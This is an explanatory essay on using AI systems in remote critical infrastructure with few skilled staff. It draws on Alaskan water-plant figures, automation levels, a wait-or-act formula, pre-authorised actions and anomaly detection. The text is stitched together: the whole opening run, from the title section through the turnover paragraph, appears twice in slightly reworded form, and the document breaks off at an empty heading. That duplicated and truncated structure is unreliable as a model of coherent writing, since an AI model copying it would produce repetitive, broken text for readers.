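# AI-managed critical infrastructure where skilled staff are scarce: delegation, oversight, failure and self-reliance

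## Infrastructure run by very few people

Critical infrastructure means the assets and systems, physical or virtual, that maintain a society's health, safety, security and economic life. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) takes this definition from European Union policy, where a 2022 directive names eleven sectors, including energy, drinking water, wastewater and digital infrastructure. In a city, each of these services has its own company, with a control room and repair crews. One or two residents may run the whole plant in a village of a few hundred people in Alaska, northern Canada or the Australian interior, and the nearest control engineer may have to fly in on a small plane.

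The services also depend on one another. Where winters are hard, a water system needs electricity to keep the water moving and often to heat it so that it doesn't freeze. In December 2024 the Alaskan village of Kiana lost its water when the system froze. The Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation's *Annual Report Federal Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) attributes this to power outages, failures of the remote monitoring, and operator error. The line that brings raw water to the plant froze first, then the distribution pipes, and then the rest of the system. Specialists from the Maniilaq Association, the regional health organisation, helped the village thaw the raw water line and restore drinking water.

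An AI system could help by monitoring such a plant, and perhaps acting on it, but how much it could add depends on what the existing control equipment does and on who is at hand when that equipment stops working. Kiana already had remote monitoring, which was one of the things that failed.

### Layers of control

Operational technology is the computers and devices that measure and control physical equipment such as pumps, generators and valves. Engineers usually describe it with the Purdue Model, which arranges the equipment in levels from the sensor up to the office. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries, describes uses of AI at each level, some established and others only potential.

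| Level | What sits there | Uses of AI, established or potential |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, motors, valves | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), operator screens | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to the operator |
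| 3: site-wide supervision | Archives of plant data, production management | Forecasts of maintenance needs, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office computers, company-wide systems | Language models and agents for office work, analysis of plant data, threat detection |

A temperature sensor on a water pipe sends its reading to a PLC, a small rugged computer that repeats one short program, which switches on the heater if the pipe is colder than the set point. The SCADA system collects values from all the PLCs on the site, displays them on a screen, raises alarms, and lets a person change a set point or start a pump remotely. Above that is the business network, which handles bills, reports and email. A mistake in the business network might waste a maintenance trip, while a mistake in a PLC can close a valve or stop a generator.

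The safety system is separate from all this, with its own sensors and logic. Its only function is to shut equipment down before it injures someone or destroys itself. A boiler, for example, has a cut-out that stops the burner at a fixed temperature regardless of the PLC's commands. In a large plant the safety system is a separate set of controllers, while in a small one it may be just a relief valve and a few hard-wired switches.

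### Unattended plant before AI

Engineers ran equipment unattended long before machine learning. A float switch can control a pumping station by starting the pump when the tank runs low and stopping it when the tank is full. In an electrical substation, protective relays measure the current and open a breaker when they detect a fault. On overhead lines, the breaker often closes again automatically after a short wait, because many faults, such as a branch touching the wire, clear on their own. A small hydropower station has a governor that holds the turbine's speed steady by adjusting the water flow, and a separate trip that stops the turbine if it spins too fast. Once telephone lines and radio could carry readings and commands, one control room could look after many such sites.

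Such control rooms can now be bought off the shelf. econext's *Opportunities for Digital, Remote, and Autonomous Operations in Clean Energy*, a discussion paper from Newfoundland and Labrador, lists remote operations centres among the technologies the province could adopt without adaptation. The benefits it cites, including less travel and lower labour costs, come from a consultant's high-level survey, not from measurements at working sites.

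All this equipment follows fixed rules that someone who knew the machine wrote in advance. Such rules work well for the faults the designer foresaw, provided that somebody can repair the automation itself. In the Alaskan village of Ambler, nobody could do so reliably. One complex PLC panel controlled every part of the water treatment plant, and over five years its faults repeatedly disrupted the pressure in the pipes. The eventual remedy, according to the Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation, was to install new pressure switches and pressure controls that worked independently of the panel, after which the village had fewer pressure outages. An AI layer on top of the panel would have inherited its faults and added another system that nobody in Ambler could repair.

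### How few people, and how far away

Alaska publishes unusually full figures on who runs its village plants. Since 1981 the state has supported Remote Maintenance Workers, travelling specialists who train local operators, help with maintenance and travel out in emergencies. In the year to September 2025, sixteen full-time workers and one half-time worker served 190 communities, or between eleven and twelve each. Many of these communities can be reached only by air or boat. The specialists made 220 routine trips, compared with 350 planned, and 40 emergency trips. They also took 7,002 telephone calls from communities asking for help, about 19 a day and 27 for every trip. Most specialist help in rural Alaska therefore already reaches the person at the plant by telephone.

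That person changes often. During the year 61% of the communities in the program changed their primary operator at least once, up from 44% the year before. Turnover among primary operators reached 113% in at least one region, so some posts must have changed hands more than once. Of the 157 systems that need a certified operator, 81 had a primary operator certified at the right level and only 43 had a backup who was. The Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation's *Alaska Operator Certification Program Annual Report* gives a compliance rate of 82% for all 641 public water systems in the state in the year to June 2024, so the villages are well behind the rest. The gap widens as the treatment process gets more complex, which is a problem for proposals to solve a shortage of skill with more equipment.

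The specialists are hard to keep too. Two left for the Anchorage city utility, and one vacancy took ten months to fill. Even so, the Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation recorded no catastrophic water or wastewater system failures from poor operation or maintenance in the villages it supports. The department credits training, constant contact and quick response, though it also notes that the winter was mild. The program cost about $4.17 million, or roughly $22,000 per community. An AI system for village plants has to be judged against this program's record and price rather than against having no staff at all.

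High turnover is avoidable. The Alaska Native Tribal Health Consortium's *2023 Report on Activities* (2024) gives an operator retention rate of 96% for its Alaska Rural Utility Collaborative. The collaborative hires and trains operators and backup staff in each member community, pays good wages and benefits, and gives them engineers to call on. The figure is self-reported, and the collaborative has conditions for membership, so its members may have been better-run villages to begin with. I still expect good pay and a trained backup to help many villages more than any software would.

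## Infrastructure run by very few people

Critical infrastructure consists of the physical or virtual assets and systems that maintain a society's health, safety, security and economic life. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) takes this definition from the European Union, where a 2022 directive names eleven sectors, including energy, drinking water, wastewater and digital infrastructure. In a city, each of these services has its own company, control room and repair crews. In a village of a few hundred people in Alaska, northern Canada or the Australian interior, one or two residents may run the whole plant, and the nearest control engineer may have to come by small aircraft.

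The services also depend on one another. Where winters are hard, a water system needs electricity to run its pumps and often the heaters that stop it freezing. In December 2024 the Alaskan village of Kiana lost its water when the line that brings raw water to the plant froze, followed by the distribution pipes and then the entire system. The Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation's *Annual Report Federal Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) attributes the loss to power outages, failures of the remote monitoring, and operator error. Specialists from the Maniilaq Association, the regional health organisation, helped the village thaw the raw water line and restore drinking water.

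Kiana already had remote monitoring, and it was one of the things that failed. An AI system could monitor such a plant and perhaps act on it, but how much this would help depends on what the existing control equipment does and who is at hand when that equipment stops working.

### Layers of control

Operational technology consists of the computers and devices that measure and control physical equipment such as pumps, generators and valves. Engineers often describe it with the Purdue Model, which arranges the equipment in levels from the sensor up to the office. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies, describes uses of AI at each level, some established and others only potential.

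| Level | What sits there | Uses of AI, established or potential |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, motors, valves | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), operator screens | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to the operator |
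| 3: site-wide supervision | Archives of plant data, production management | Forecasts of maintenance needs, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office computers, company-wide systems | Language models and agents for office work, analysis of plant data, threat detection |

At the lowest level, a sensor on a water pipe sends its temperature reading to a PLC, a small rugged computer that runs one short program repeatedly. The program switches on a heater if the pipe is colder than the set point. The SCADA system collects values from the site's PLCs, displays them, raises alarms, and lets a person change a set point or start a pump remotely. Above that is the business network, which handles bills, reports and email. A mistake in the business network might waste a maintenance trip, but a mistake in a PLC can close a valve or stop a generator.

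The safety system is separate from all this. It has its own sensors and logic, and its only function is to shut equipment down before the equipment injures someone or destroys itself. A boiler, for example, has a cut-out that stops the burner at a fixed temperature whatever the PLC commands. In a large plant the safety system is a separate set of controllers, while in a small one it may be only a relief valve and a few hard-wired switches.

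### Unattended plant before AI

Engineers were leaving equipment to run unattended long before machine learning. In a pumping station, a float switch can start the pump when the tank runs low and stop it when the tank is full. In an electrical substation, protective relays measure the current and open a breaker when they detect a fault. On overhead lines, the breaker often closes again automatically after a short wait, because many faults, such as a branch touching the wire, clear on their own. In a small hydropower station, a governor keeps the turbine's speed steady by adjusting the flow of water, and a trip stops the turbine if it spins too fast. Once telephone lines and radio could carry readings and commands, staff in one control room could monitor and operate many such sites.

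econext's *Opportunities for Digital, Remote, and Autonomous Operations in Clean Energy*, a discussion paper from Newfoundland and Labrador, lists remote operations centres among the technologies the province could adopt without adapting them. The benefits it describes, including less travel and lower labour costs, come from a consultant's high-level survey, not from measurements at working sites.

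All this equipment follows fixed rules that someone who knew the machine wrote in advance. That works well for the faults the designer foresaw, as long as someone can keep the automation itself in repair, which proved difficult in the Alaskan village of Ambler. One complex PLC panel controlled every part of the water treatment plant, and over five years problems with the panel repeatedly disrupted the pressure in the pipes. According to the Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation, the eventual remedy was to install new pressure switches and controls that worked independently of the panel, after which the village had fewer pressure outages. An AI layer on top of the panel would have been affected by the same faults and given the village another system to maintain.

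### How few people, and how far away

Alaska publishes unusually detailed figures on who runs its village plants. Since 1981 the state has supported Remote Maintenance Workers, travelling specialists who train local operators, help with maintenance and respond to emergencies in person. In the year to September 2025 the program had sixteen full-time posts and one half-time post for 190 communities, or one for every eleven to twelve communities. Many of these communities can be reached only by air or boat. The specialists made 220 routine trips, against 350 planned, and 40 emergency trips. They also took 7,002 telephone calls for help, about nineteen a day and 27 for every trip. Much of the specialist help in rural Alaska is therefore already given by telephone to whoever is at the plant.

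The primary operator changes often. During the year, 61% of the communities in the program had at least one change of primary operator, up from 44% the year before. Regional turnover among primary operators reached as high as 113%, so some posts must have turned over more than once. Of the 157 systems that need a certified operator, 81 had a primary operator with the right level of certificate and only 43 had a backup with one. The Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation's *Alaska Operator Certification Program Annual Report* gives a compliance rate of 82% for all 641 public water systems in the state in the year to June 2024, so the villages are well behind the rest. The shortfall is also larger where the treatment process is more complex, which is a problem for proposals to make up for missing skill with more equipment.

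The specialists are hard to keep too. Two of them left for the Anchorage city utility, and one replacement took ten months to find. Even so, the Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation recorded no catastrophic failure from poor operation or maintenance in the villages it supports. It credits training, constant contact and quick response, though a milder winter also helped to keep emergency trips down. The program cost about $4.17 million, or roughly $22,000 per community. An AI system in a village plant should be compared with that record and cost, rather than with an unstaffed plant.

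High turnover is not inevitable. ANTHC's *2023 Report on Activities* (2024), from the Alaska Native Tribal Health Consortium, reports 96% operator retention at a collaborative of rural utilities that hires and trains operators and backup staff in each community, offers good wages and benefits, and gives them access to engineers. The consortium reported this figure itself, and the collaborative sets conditions for full membership, so its member villages may have been better run to begin with. Still, decent wages and trained backup staff may help some villages more than any software would.

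Canada's federal briefings mainly show the effects of the shortage. A long-term drinking water advisory warns a community that its tap water may be unsafe. Indigenous Services Canada's *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Indigenous and Northern Affairs (INAN)* (2025) counts 38 such advisories on First Nations reserves in late November 2025, and attributes 18 of them to how the plant is run rather than to deficient infrastructure. The department's *Question Period Note* (2026) puts the number at 40, in 37 communities, by April 2026, and adds that a community may issue an advisory simply because it has no operator in place. Still, 97% of public systems on reserves meet the national guidelines.

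National Observer (2024) reported that some First Nations run their water treatment plants with a single certified operator, and described an Ontario internship in which eight trainees built up 1,800 hours of experience, about a year of full-time work. Remote communities also have trouble getting supplies and contractors. The officials who advise on water safety are short-handed too. Indigenous Services Canada's *Evaluation of the Water and Wastewater On-Reserve Program* counted 108 environmental public health officers, two-thirds of the number needed for their full range of duties.

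Small systems are common in the rest of the United States too. Goulette (2025), testifying to a Senate committee from a small rural utility, said that 94% of West Virginia's 415 community water systems serve fewer than 10,000 people and must follow the same rules as a large city's system. Stephens, who works with rural utilities, writes in the Pagosa Daily Post's *EPA ‘Back-to-Basics’ Blueprint Could Help Rural Drinking Water Systems* (2026) that a small community may have one to five employees for the entire utility, though this is based on one person's experience, not a census. The EPA, the federal regulator, has been meeting with water systems and states about a possible widespread shortage of qualified workers as the present generation retires.

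In Australia, a single utility can serve dozens of remote communities. Power and Water's *Indigenous Essential Services Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) covers 72 remote communities and 79 smaller outstations in the Northern Territory. In Western Australia, Horizon Power took over the power supply of 117 remote Aboriginal communities when the state transferred responsibility in July 2023. These figures don't show how many staff work at each site, but they explain the appeal of monitoring many sites from one room.

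Most of these figures concern water, probably because regulators certify water operators and therefore count them. Village power stations depend on the same small populations and the same flights, so their staffing is unlikely to be much better.

### What AI adds to fixed automation

On a Sunday in March 2025, Nick Sanders, a Remote Maintenance Worker, was monitoring the water system of Kwethluk, in western Alaska, over a remote link when he noticed that its heating had failed. He phoned the local operators and talked them through the problem, then flew in the next day and helped them install a new winter intake line. While there, he also remotely helped another village, Nunapitchuk, avoid a freeze-up.

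Sanders noticed the fault, worked out what it meant, explained it to people with less training, and helped with the physical work. Fixed automation can do only part of the first task. It can sound an alarm when the temperature falls below a set level, and switch on a heater if someone has written that rule.

A machine learning model that has learned from past data how pump current, outdoor temperature and pipe temperature normally move together can flag a slow decline before any single reading crosses its alarm limit. But unlike an alarm limit, the model's rule isn't written down where an operator can read it. CISA also warns that models lose accuracy when the plant changes after training, and that good sensor data are hard to collect from scattered sites.

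A language model, the technology behind chatbots, could turn a screen of alarms and a 300-page manual into a few plain steps for a local operator. This person runs the plant day to day and may be new to the job or not yet certified for that type of plant. But developers usually build some randomness into these models, so the same question can get two different answers, and a new operator would have trouble telling which is right.

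An AI agent goes further. It is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions. In Kwethluk, an agent might have checked other sensors, started a standby pump, watched whether the temperature recovered, and called the operator if it did not. It would then be making repair decisions, which are choices about whether to restart equipment, switch to a spare, change a setting, send someone, or leave things alone. It could not have installed the intake line. If the agent handles every routine fault, the operators may also lose the skill to run the plant by hand.

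In 2026, predictive models are the established use of AI in infrastructure. CISA describes them as typical of levels 0 to 3, close to the machinery, and language models as typical of the business levels, where they may work on data exported from the plant. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), argues that AI is becoming essential to managing the US energy grid and protecting communications networks, and that adoption is moving faster than the safeguards. This claim is about American infrastructure as a whole and is not evidence about villages. Sharma and Pursiainen propose full automation for tasks such as balancing a grid within milliseconds, and human approval before an AI system restores a failed service, but they do not report anyone dividing the work this way. On this evidence, an agent that makes repair decisions in a remote power station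 or water plant is still a proposal.

### The example settlement

The settlement described here and all its figures are invented. It has 600 people. Its power station combines diesel generators, solar panels and a battery, and its water plant needs heat to keep the water from freezing. One trained operator runs both, with a part-time helper. Specialists are two days away in good weather. A satellite link connects the settlement to a distant operations centre, where one person on duty watches 20 such sites.

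The control layers are all present on a small scale. Sensors report tank levels, pipe temperatures and battery charge. PLCs start and stop the pumps and generators. A SCADA screen in the power station shows the operator what is happening, and a satellite link sends the same information to the operations centre. Separate cut-outs protect the boiler and the generators. An AI system could run on a computer in the settlement or at the far end of the link, but a remote system would be of no use whenever the link was down.

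The settlement is fairly well off by Alaskan standards, since nearly half of the village systems there lack a primary operator with the right certificate, but it has little backup for its one operator. If all 20 sites are the same size, the person on duty oversees water and power for 12,000 people. If operators also leave at the rate recorded in Alaska in 2025, about 12 of the 20 sites will have a new one within the year. The person on duty will then often be calling an operator who has never seen the plant in winter.

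## Which decisions can be handed to an AI system

When the heating failed in Kwethluk, somebody had to notice the fall in temperature, work out the cause, choose a remedy and carry it out. An AI system could take over any of these steps and leave the rest to people. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, so an operator who buys an AI system for a water plant has to decide how much of each stage to hand over.

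### Stages and levels

A level of automation describes how much of a task the machine does without a person. The best-known scale goes back to the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank and has ten levels, from a person doing everything at level 1 to the computer acting without any human involvement at level 10. The levels in between matter most for a remote plant. At level 5 the computer proposes one action and carries it out if a person approves. At level 6 it announces the action and carries it out unless a person vetoes it within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and reports afterwards.

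If nobody answers, the system does not act at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. This difference might seldom matter in a well-staffed control room. At the example settlement, requests will often go unanswered because the one person on duty may be busy with any of 19 other sites, or the satellite link may be down.

Observing is the easiest stage to hand over. An AI system can read every temperature in the water plant every few seconds, and it doesn't need the ability to change anything. CISA recommends designs that push data out of the plant's control network, so that the AI has no standing connection back into it and cannot stop a pump if it misjudges the pump's condition.

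Diagnosis is riskier to delegate than it looks, because every later decision depends on it. If the AI diagnoses a failed heater when a stuck valve is making a pipe cold, the operator will be choosing among remedies for the wrong fault. An operator who approves a remedy without going back to the readings has not checked the diagnosis.

In *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, Cruzes (2026) proposes that an AI system test each action on a digital twin, a simulation of the real equipment, before carrying it out within set limits. The proposal concerns data centres and optical networks. A village water plant would need someone to build the simulation and correct it after every repair, which seems difficult for a village that already struggles to keep a control panel working.

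Stages and levels help to organise a design, but they may not predict how people will behave once the plant is running. Jamieson and Skraaning accept another researcher's criticism that such models may not describe operators in complex systems, because the outcome depends on more than human information processing. For example, an operator who has just worked a 14-hour day may approve whatever the AI system recommends.

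### Four properties of a decision

How much authority an AI system should have depends on the decision, and four properties matter most:

- **Reversibility:** whether people can undo the action, and how fast.
- **Worst outcome:** the most serious result of a wrong decision, even if it is unlikely.
- **Time to harm:** how long the fault can last before it seriously damages people or equipment.
- **Checkability:** whether anyone can soon see if the action worked.

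An action that is easy to undo can still do a lot of damage if nobody notices it was wrong. A low disinfectant dose takes a minute to correct, but people may drink the water for a week before a test shows the problem.

The table applies these properties to eight decisions at the example settlement. The times and outcomes are invented, like the settlement, and assume deep winter cold.

| Decision | Can people undo it? | Worst outcome if wrong | Time to harm if nobody acts | How to check it | Authority |
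|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag an unusual pump current | Yes, by ignoring the alert | Wasted inspection or missed fault | Days | Operator inspects the pump | AI alone |
| Book a generator service | Yes, until someone flies in | Wasted flight | Weeks | Service report | AI proposes, operator approves |
| Switch to the standby circulation pump | Yes, in minutes | Damaged standby pump | 4 hours | Flow and temperature, in minutes | AI acts once, then reports |
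| Cut power to buildings on an agreed list when the battery is low | Yes, at once | A building without heat for an hour or two | 30 minutes | Meter readings, in seconds | AI acts, then reports |
| Restart a generator that has tripped | Not if the restart damages the engine | Wrecked engine, 72 hours to repair | 4 hours | Inspection before the restart | Operator inspects, then approves |
| Change the disinfectant dose | Not once people have drunk the water | Widespread illness | Hours to days | Operator tests the tap water | AI proposes, operator tests and approves |
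| Drain the water mains before they freeze | Slowly, over days | Days without water for drinking or fires | 4 hours | Hard to check from a distance | Operator decides under a written plan |
| Override the boiler's safety cut-out | No | Explosion and deaths | 4 hours, from loss of heat | No safe way | Never the AI |

The AI should have more authority to switch pumps than to restart a generator, even though both mean starting a machine and the settlement has four hours for either. If the standby pump is the wrong remedy, the flow and temperature readings will show it within minutes, and the AI can switch back. A generator usually trips for a reason, and if that reason was low oil pressure, a restart can destroy the engine. A person standing beside it may see oil on the floor that no sensor detects.

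The low-risk end of the table resembles a fictional example in guidance that CISA and its partner agencies published in December 2025. In the example, an AI system predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, with a target of cutting downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. If the prediction is wrong, the owner may replace a part too early, but a month gives a mechanic plenty of time to inspect the machine first.

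### A rule for acting or waiting

For decisions in the middle of the table, simple arithmetic shows when it is worth waiting for a person. Suppose a fault has cut off a service and the AI has chosen a remedy. The AI is right with probability p, and a person would be right with probability q. A wrong action adds H hours to the outage. The service stays off for the t hours the person takes to answer.

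If the AI acts at once, the expected loss is (1 − p)H. If it waits, the settlement loses t hours for certain and may still get a wrong answer, so the expected loss is t + (1 − q)H. Acting is better when

(1 − p)H < t + (1 − q)H.

Subtracting (1 − q)H from both sides leaves (q − p)H < t. When the person is more accurate than the AI, it follows that the AI should act if

H < t / (q − p).

The limit on the right is the largest mistake worth risking to avoid the wait. The table below shows this limit for a person who is correct 99% of the time. The accuracies are invented. A wait of twenty minutes represents a quiet day at the operations centre, and five hours represents a day when one storm sets off alarms at many sites.

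| AI accuracy (p) | Wait for a person (t) | Limit on the cost of a wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 20 minutes | about 17 hours |
| 0.97 | 5 hours | 250 hours |
| 0.90 | 20 minutes | about 4 hours |
| 0.90 | 5 hours | about 56 hours |

On a quiet day, the AI should ask before any action that could lose more than 17 hours if it is wrong. When the wait for a reply is five hours, that limit rises to more than ten days.

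*Human versus automation in responding to failures* sets out an earlier and more careful criterion of this kind, for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It uses separate probabilities for misses and false alarms, the costs and benefits of each outcome, and how likely a failure was beforehand. A single accuracy figure doesn't show these differences. For example, if 97% of alarms need no action, a system that never acts is right 97% of the time but misses every real fault.

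The simple rule also depends on the service being off during the wait. If the fault has cut the water pressure by half, and people count that as half an outage, each hour of waiting does half as much harm and the limit also halves. If the AI has only spotted an early warning, waiting does no harm yet, so the AI should ask. The rule also leaves out any harm that cannot be measured in hours of outage. No length of outage is equivalent to a boiler explosion, so the AI is given no control over the safety cut-out, whatever p and t are.

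### Authority widens when accuracy is least known

The limit depends on the wait and the AI's accuracy, which tend to change together. A storm that keeps the operations centre busy for five hours also produces conditions the AI has rarely handled, such as ice on sensors, several faults at once, or a generator running at an unusual load. If the AI's accuracy falls from 0.97 on a quiet day to 0.90 in such a storm, its error rate more than triples. The limit also more than triples, from 17 hours to 56, because the wait is so much longer.

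That wider authority is correct if the true figure is 0.90. The danger is that the operator will probably know only the 0.97 measured in ordinary weather, and will set the limit at 250 hours.

Suppose an autumn storm trips the settlement's last working generator before the deep cold arrives, so that waiting means hours without power but nothing freezes. A wrong restart wrecks the engine, which takes 72 hours to repair. If the AI's accuracy is 0.97, restarting immediately loses 2.2 hours of power on average and waiting loses 5.7, so the AI should restart. If its accuracy is 0.90, restarting immediately loses 7.2 hours on average, so the AI should wait, although it may look equally confident in both cases.

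Accuracy in storms is hard to measure because storm decisions are much rarer than ordinary ones. Even in ordinary conditions, it takes roughly 1,100 checked decisions to estimate an accuracy near 0.97 to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. If the AI made 20 storm decisions and got every one right, its true accuracy could still be as low as 0.86, which would change the five-hour limit to about 38 hours.

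An operator can rearrange the rule to find the accuracy that an action requires, q − t/H. For the 72-hour generator mistake and a five-hour wait, the AI must be right at least 92% of the time in storms. Demonstrating that accuracy would take nearly 40 correct storm decisions in a row. Few remote sites will have such a record, so the cautious course is to base the AI's authority in storms on the lowest accuracy consistent with the evidence. For the generator, that means leaving the restart to the operator on site.

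The person's accuracy can change too. Bainbridge (1983) argues in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator rather than remove them. One approach she examines is to leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. An operator who no longer handles ordinary faults gets less practice for the unusual ones. If q falls from 0.99 to 0.97 as a result, it equals the AI's accuracy, so q − p is zero and the limit disappears. The rule would then justify handing over everything only because people had got worse. The limit also disappears if a tired supervisor approves every proposal, because the answer is then no more accurate than the AI's and the wait is wasted.

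### The December 2025 guidance

The nine agencies are much more restrictive than the rule would be. CISA and its partners write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology, because it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information. Safety here means preventing physical harm to people or property. That plainly covers the boiler cut-out and the disinfectant dose, and arguably a pump that keeps the mains from freezing.

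The agencies also tell owners to limit how far AI can actively control equipment without a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve each action before it happens. They distinguish passive systems, which make recommendations, from active ones, which directly influence the equipment. Recommendations can go through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. Active systems call for more caution, because a problem can escalate before the operator knows about it. Where an AI system updates the control logic itself, CISA suggests using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or changes of state as triggers for bringing in a person.

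The advice is voluntary, and its wording leaves room for judgement because "limit" is weaker than "forbid". Its strongest sentence is about safety decisions and singles out language models. A small predictive model that switches between two pumps is easier to test than a language model that reads the alarms and writes its own plan. The agencies also recommend first checking whether established technology would do the job, as it often will in a small plant.

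One argument for keeping a person in the loop is that an AI system may be too slow for the strict timing a control process requires. At the example settlement, however, the person is usually slower than the AI system.

### A supervisor who cannot answer in time

Suppose the circulation pump stops on a January night. The mains begin to freeze after four hours, the local operator is ill, and the operations centre needs five hours to answer. A rule that requires the AI to wait for approval gives no protection here, because the answer will arrive an hour after the mains begin to freeze. Whoever wrote the rule has in effect decided that the AI should do nothing in this situation.

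The calculation also changes, because the alternative to the AI's action is now doing nothing. Let D be the outage, in hours, if nothing is done and the mains freeze, and let H be the hours a wrong action would add. If the AI acts and has probability p of being right, the average outage is (1 − p)(D + H), since a wrong action also fails to save the mains. Acting is better when H is below pD / (1 − p). For an AI that is right only half the time, this limit is D, so acting is still worthwhile if a wrong action would do less damage than the freeze. Starting a standby pump easily passes this test when the alternative is two weeks without water.

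This argument is strong, but it depends on the fault being real. If only one such alarm in ten is genuine, doing nothing causes a tenth as much harm on average, and an AI that responds every time will wear out the standby pump for little benefit. CISA therefore tells operators to compare the number of false alarms with how often real faults occur. The argument also applies only when nobody can answer in time. On most nights the operator or the helper could reach the plant in ten minutes and feel whether the pipe is cold, so a designer who counts only the distant specialist will give the AI more authority than it needs.

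### Oversight in different infrastructures

Sharma and Pursiainen describe four ways to combine AI with human oversight. A fully automated system acts within fixed safety constraints, without routine human involvement. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can interrupt it. With a human in the loop, the system needs a person's approval to proceed. With a human in command, people set the AI's goals, its limits and the thresholds at which it calls for help, and the AI works only within these. The table lists the modes they consider most suitable for robots and similar machines in each sector.

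| Infrastructure | Routine work | Higher stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | On the loop or in the loop | In command during large outages |
| Transport | On the loop | In the loop or in command in emergencies |
| Water, wastewater and digital | On the loop for inspection | In the loop where an intervention affects safety or continuity of service |
| Health | In the loop | In command for strategic and ethical choices |
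| Food | On the loop | In the loop where failure may affect safety, the environment or supply |
| Space and other harsh environments | Fully automated or on the loop | In command for choices about the whole mission |

The classification by sector gives space systems the most autonomy and lists communication delays among their weaknesses. A probe near another planet cannot wait for an engineer on Earth to approve every movement. The classification also lists poor communications as a weakness of water systems, but it requires a person to approve any intervention that affects safety or continuity of service. That is sensible for a city utility with staff on call. The example settlement's water plant, however, has some of a space probe's communication problems, so classifying it by sector gives it too little autonomy when the link is down.

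The comparison has limits, because a failed probe does not leave 600 people without water. The assignments are also Sharma and Pursiainen's own judgement, made mostly with inspection robots and drones in mind. They do say that the choice should depend partly on response time, and they expect systems to switch between modes. Drawing on recent international standards, they add that greater autonomy is acceptable only if people can still monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time. When the satellite link fails, the operations centre can do none of this, but the local operator still can if there is a switch beside the machine and someone has shown them how to use it.

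### Authorising actions in advance

A way out of the dilemma is to get human approval before the fault happens. In summer, a specialist and the local operator can agree on a few narrow actions that the AI may take when nobody answers. This is close to having a human in command, which Sharma and Pursiainen recommend for crises.

Under an invented authorisation for the settlement, the AI must call the operator and the operations centre if the flow sensor shows that circulation has stopped and the water temperature confirms it. If nobody answers within ten minutes, it may start the standby pump once. If flow does not return within two minutes, it must stop the pump and keep calling. The permission ends on 1 May, or earlier if anyone replaces a pump or a sensor. These terms are part of the settlement's operating limits, the fixed range of settings and actions that the AI may never leave, and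 a separate controller must enforce them.

Narrow permissions make the AI's accuracy easier to check, because the operator only needs to know how often it is right about this pump, not how often it is right in general. People can test that by deliberately stopping the main pump one afternoon in October. If all 20 sites do this, they get 20 checked decisions in a season, although only in calm weather. Narrow permissions also mean that no tired person has to choose the remedy at three in the morning.

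If a pump simply stops, a PLC can follow the same instructions without any AI, and the settlement should use one. An AI system is worth adding when the fault is hard to recognise, for example when flow falls slowly over six hours, or when two sensors disagree and other readings suggest which one has failed. The AI can then judge what is wrong, but it can still take only the actions on a short, fixed list.

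Permitted actions can also be unsafe in combination. Starting a pump, switching on a pipe heater and charging the battery may each be safe, but doing all three at once could overload a generator in a storm. The agreement therefore has to limit the total load as well as each action. It also cannot cover faults that nobody foresaw. When one occurs, the AI should leave the equipment in the safest state it is allowed to reach and keep calling for help. The settlement has to accept that this will sometimes lead to an outage that a less cautious system would have prevented.

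Staff turnover is a more ordinary weakness. A new operator inherits a list of permitted actions that somebody else agreed to. Giving the list an expiry date helps, because the new operator then has to review it with a specialist before the next winter. If they can't explain why an action is on the list, they should remove it.

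## How well AI systems detect and diagnose faults

The rule for acting or waiting depends on p, the probability that the AI system has chosen the right remedy. To choose one, the system first has to detect the fault and diagnose it. Most measurements of these abilities come from recorded data, simulators and test computers, where conditions are easier than in a village water plant.

### How a learned detector works

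An anomaly detector learns what a plant's normal readings look like and raises an alarm when new readings differ too much from them. It needs no examples of failures, which is useful in a plant that has few on record.

Suppose the example settlement wants early warning that its water main is cooling. An engineer gives the model a winter of normal readings, and the model learns to predict the water temperature from the outdoor temperature, the boiler output and the pump current. Once an hour, the detector compares the prediction with the sensor's reading and calculates a score:

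score = (predicted temperature − measured temperature) / usual error

The usual error is the standard deviation of the prediction errors during normal operation. If the model predicts 6°C, the sensor reads 4.5°C and the usual error is 0.5°C, the score is 1.5 divided by 0.5, or 3. A detector with a threshold of 2.33 would raise an alarm, while a conventional alarm set at 2°C would not yet sound. All these figures are invented.

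If the prediction errors follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 2.33 causes false alarms on 1% of fault-free readings. Raising the threshold to 3.09 reduces this to 0.1%, but the water then has to get colder before the detector reacts.

A high score only means the readings are unusual. The circulation pump may be failing, or somebody may have left the pump house door open or installed a new pump that draws less current. To tell these apart, a system needs records of past faults or engineering knowledge of how each one affects the readings.

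### Why most alarms may be false

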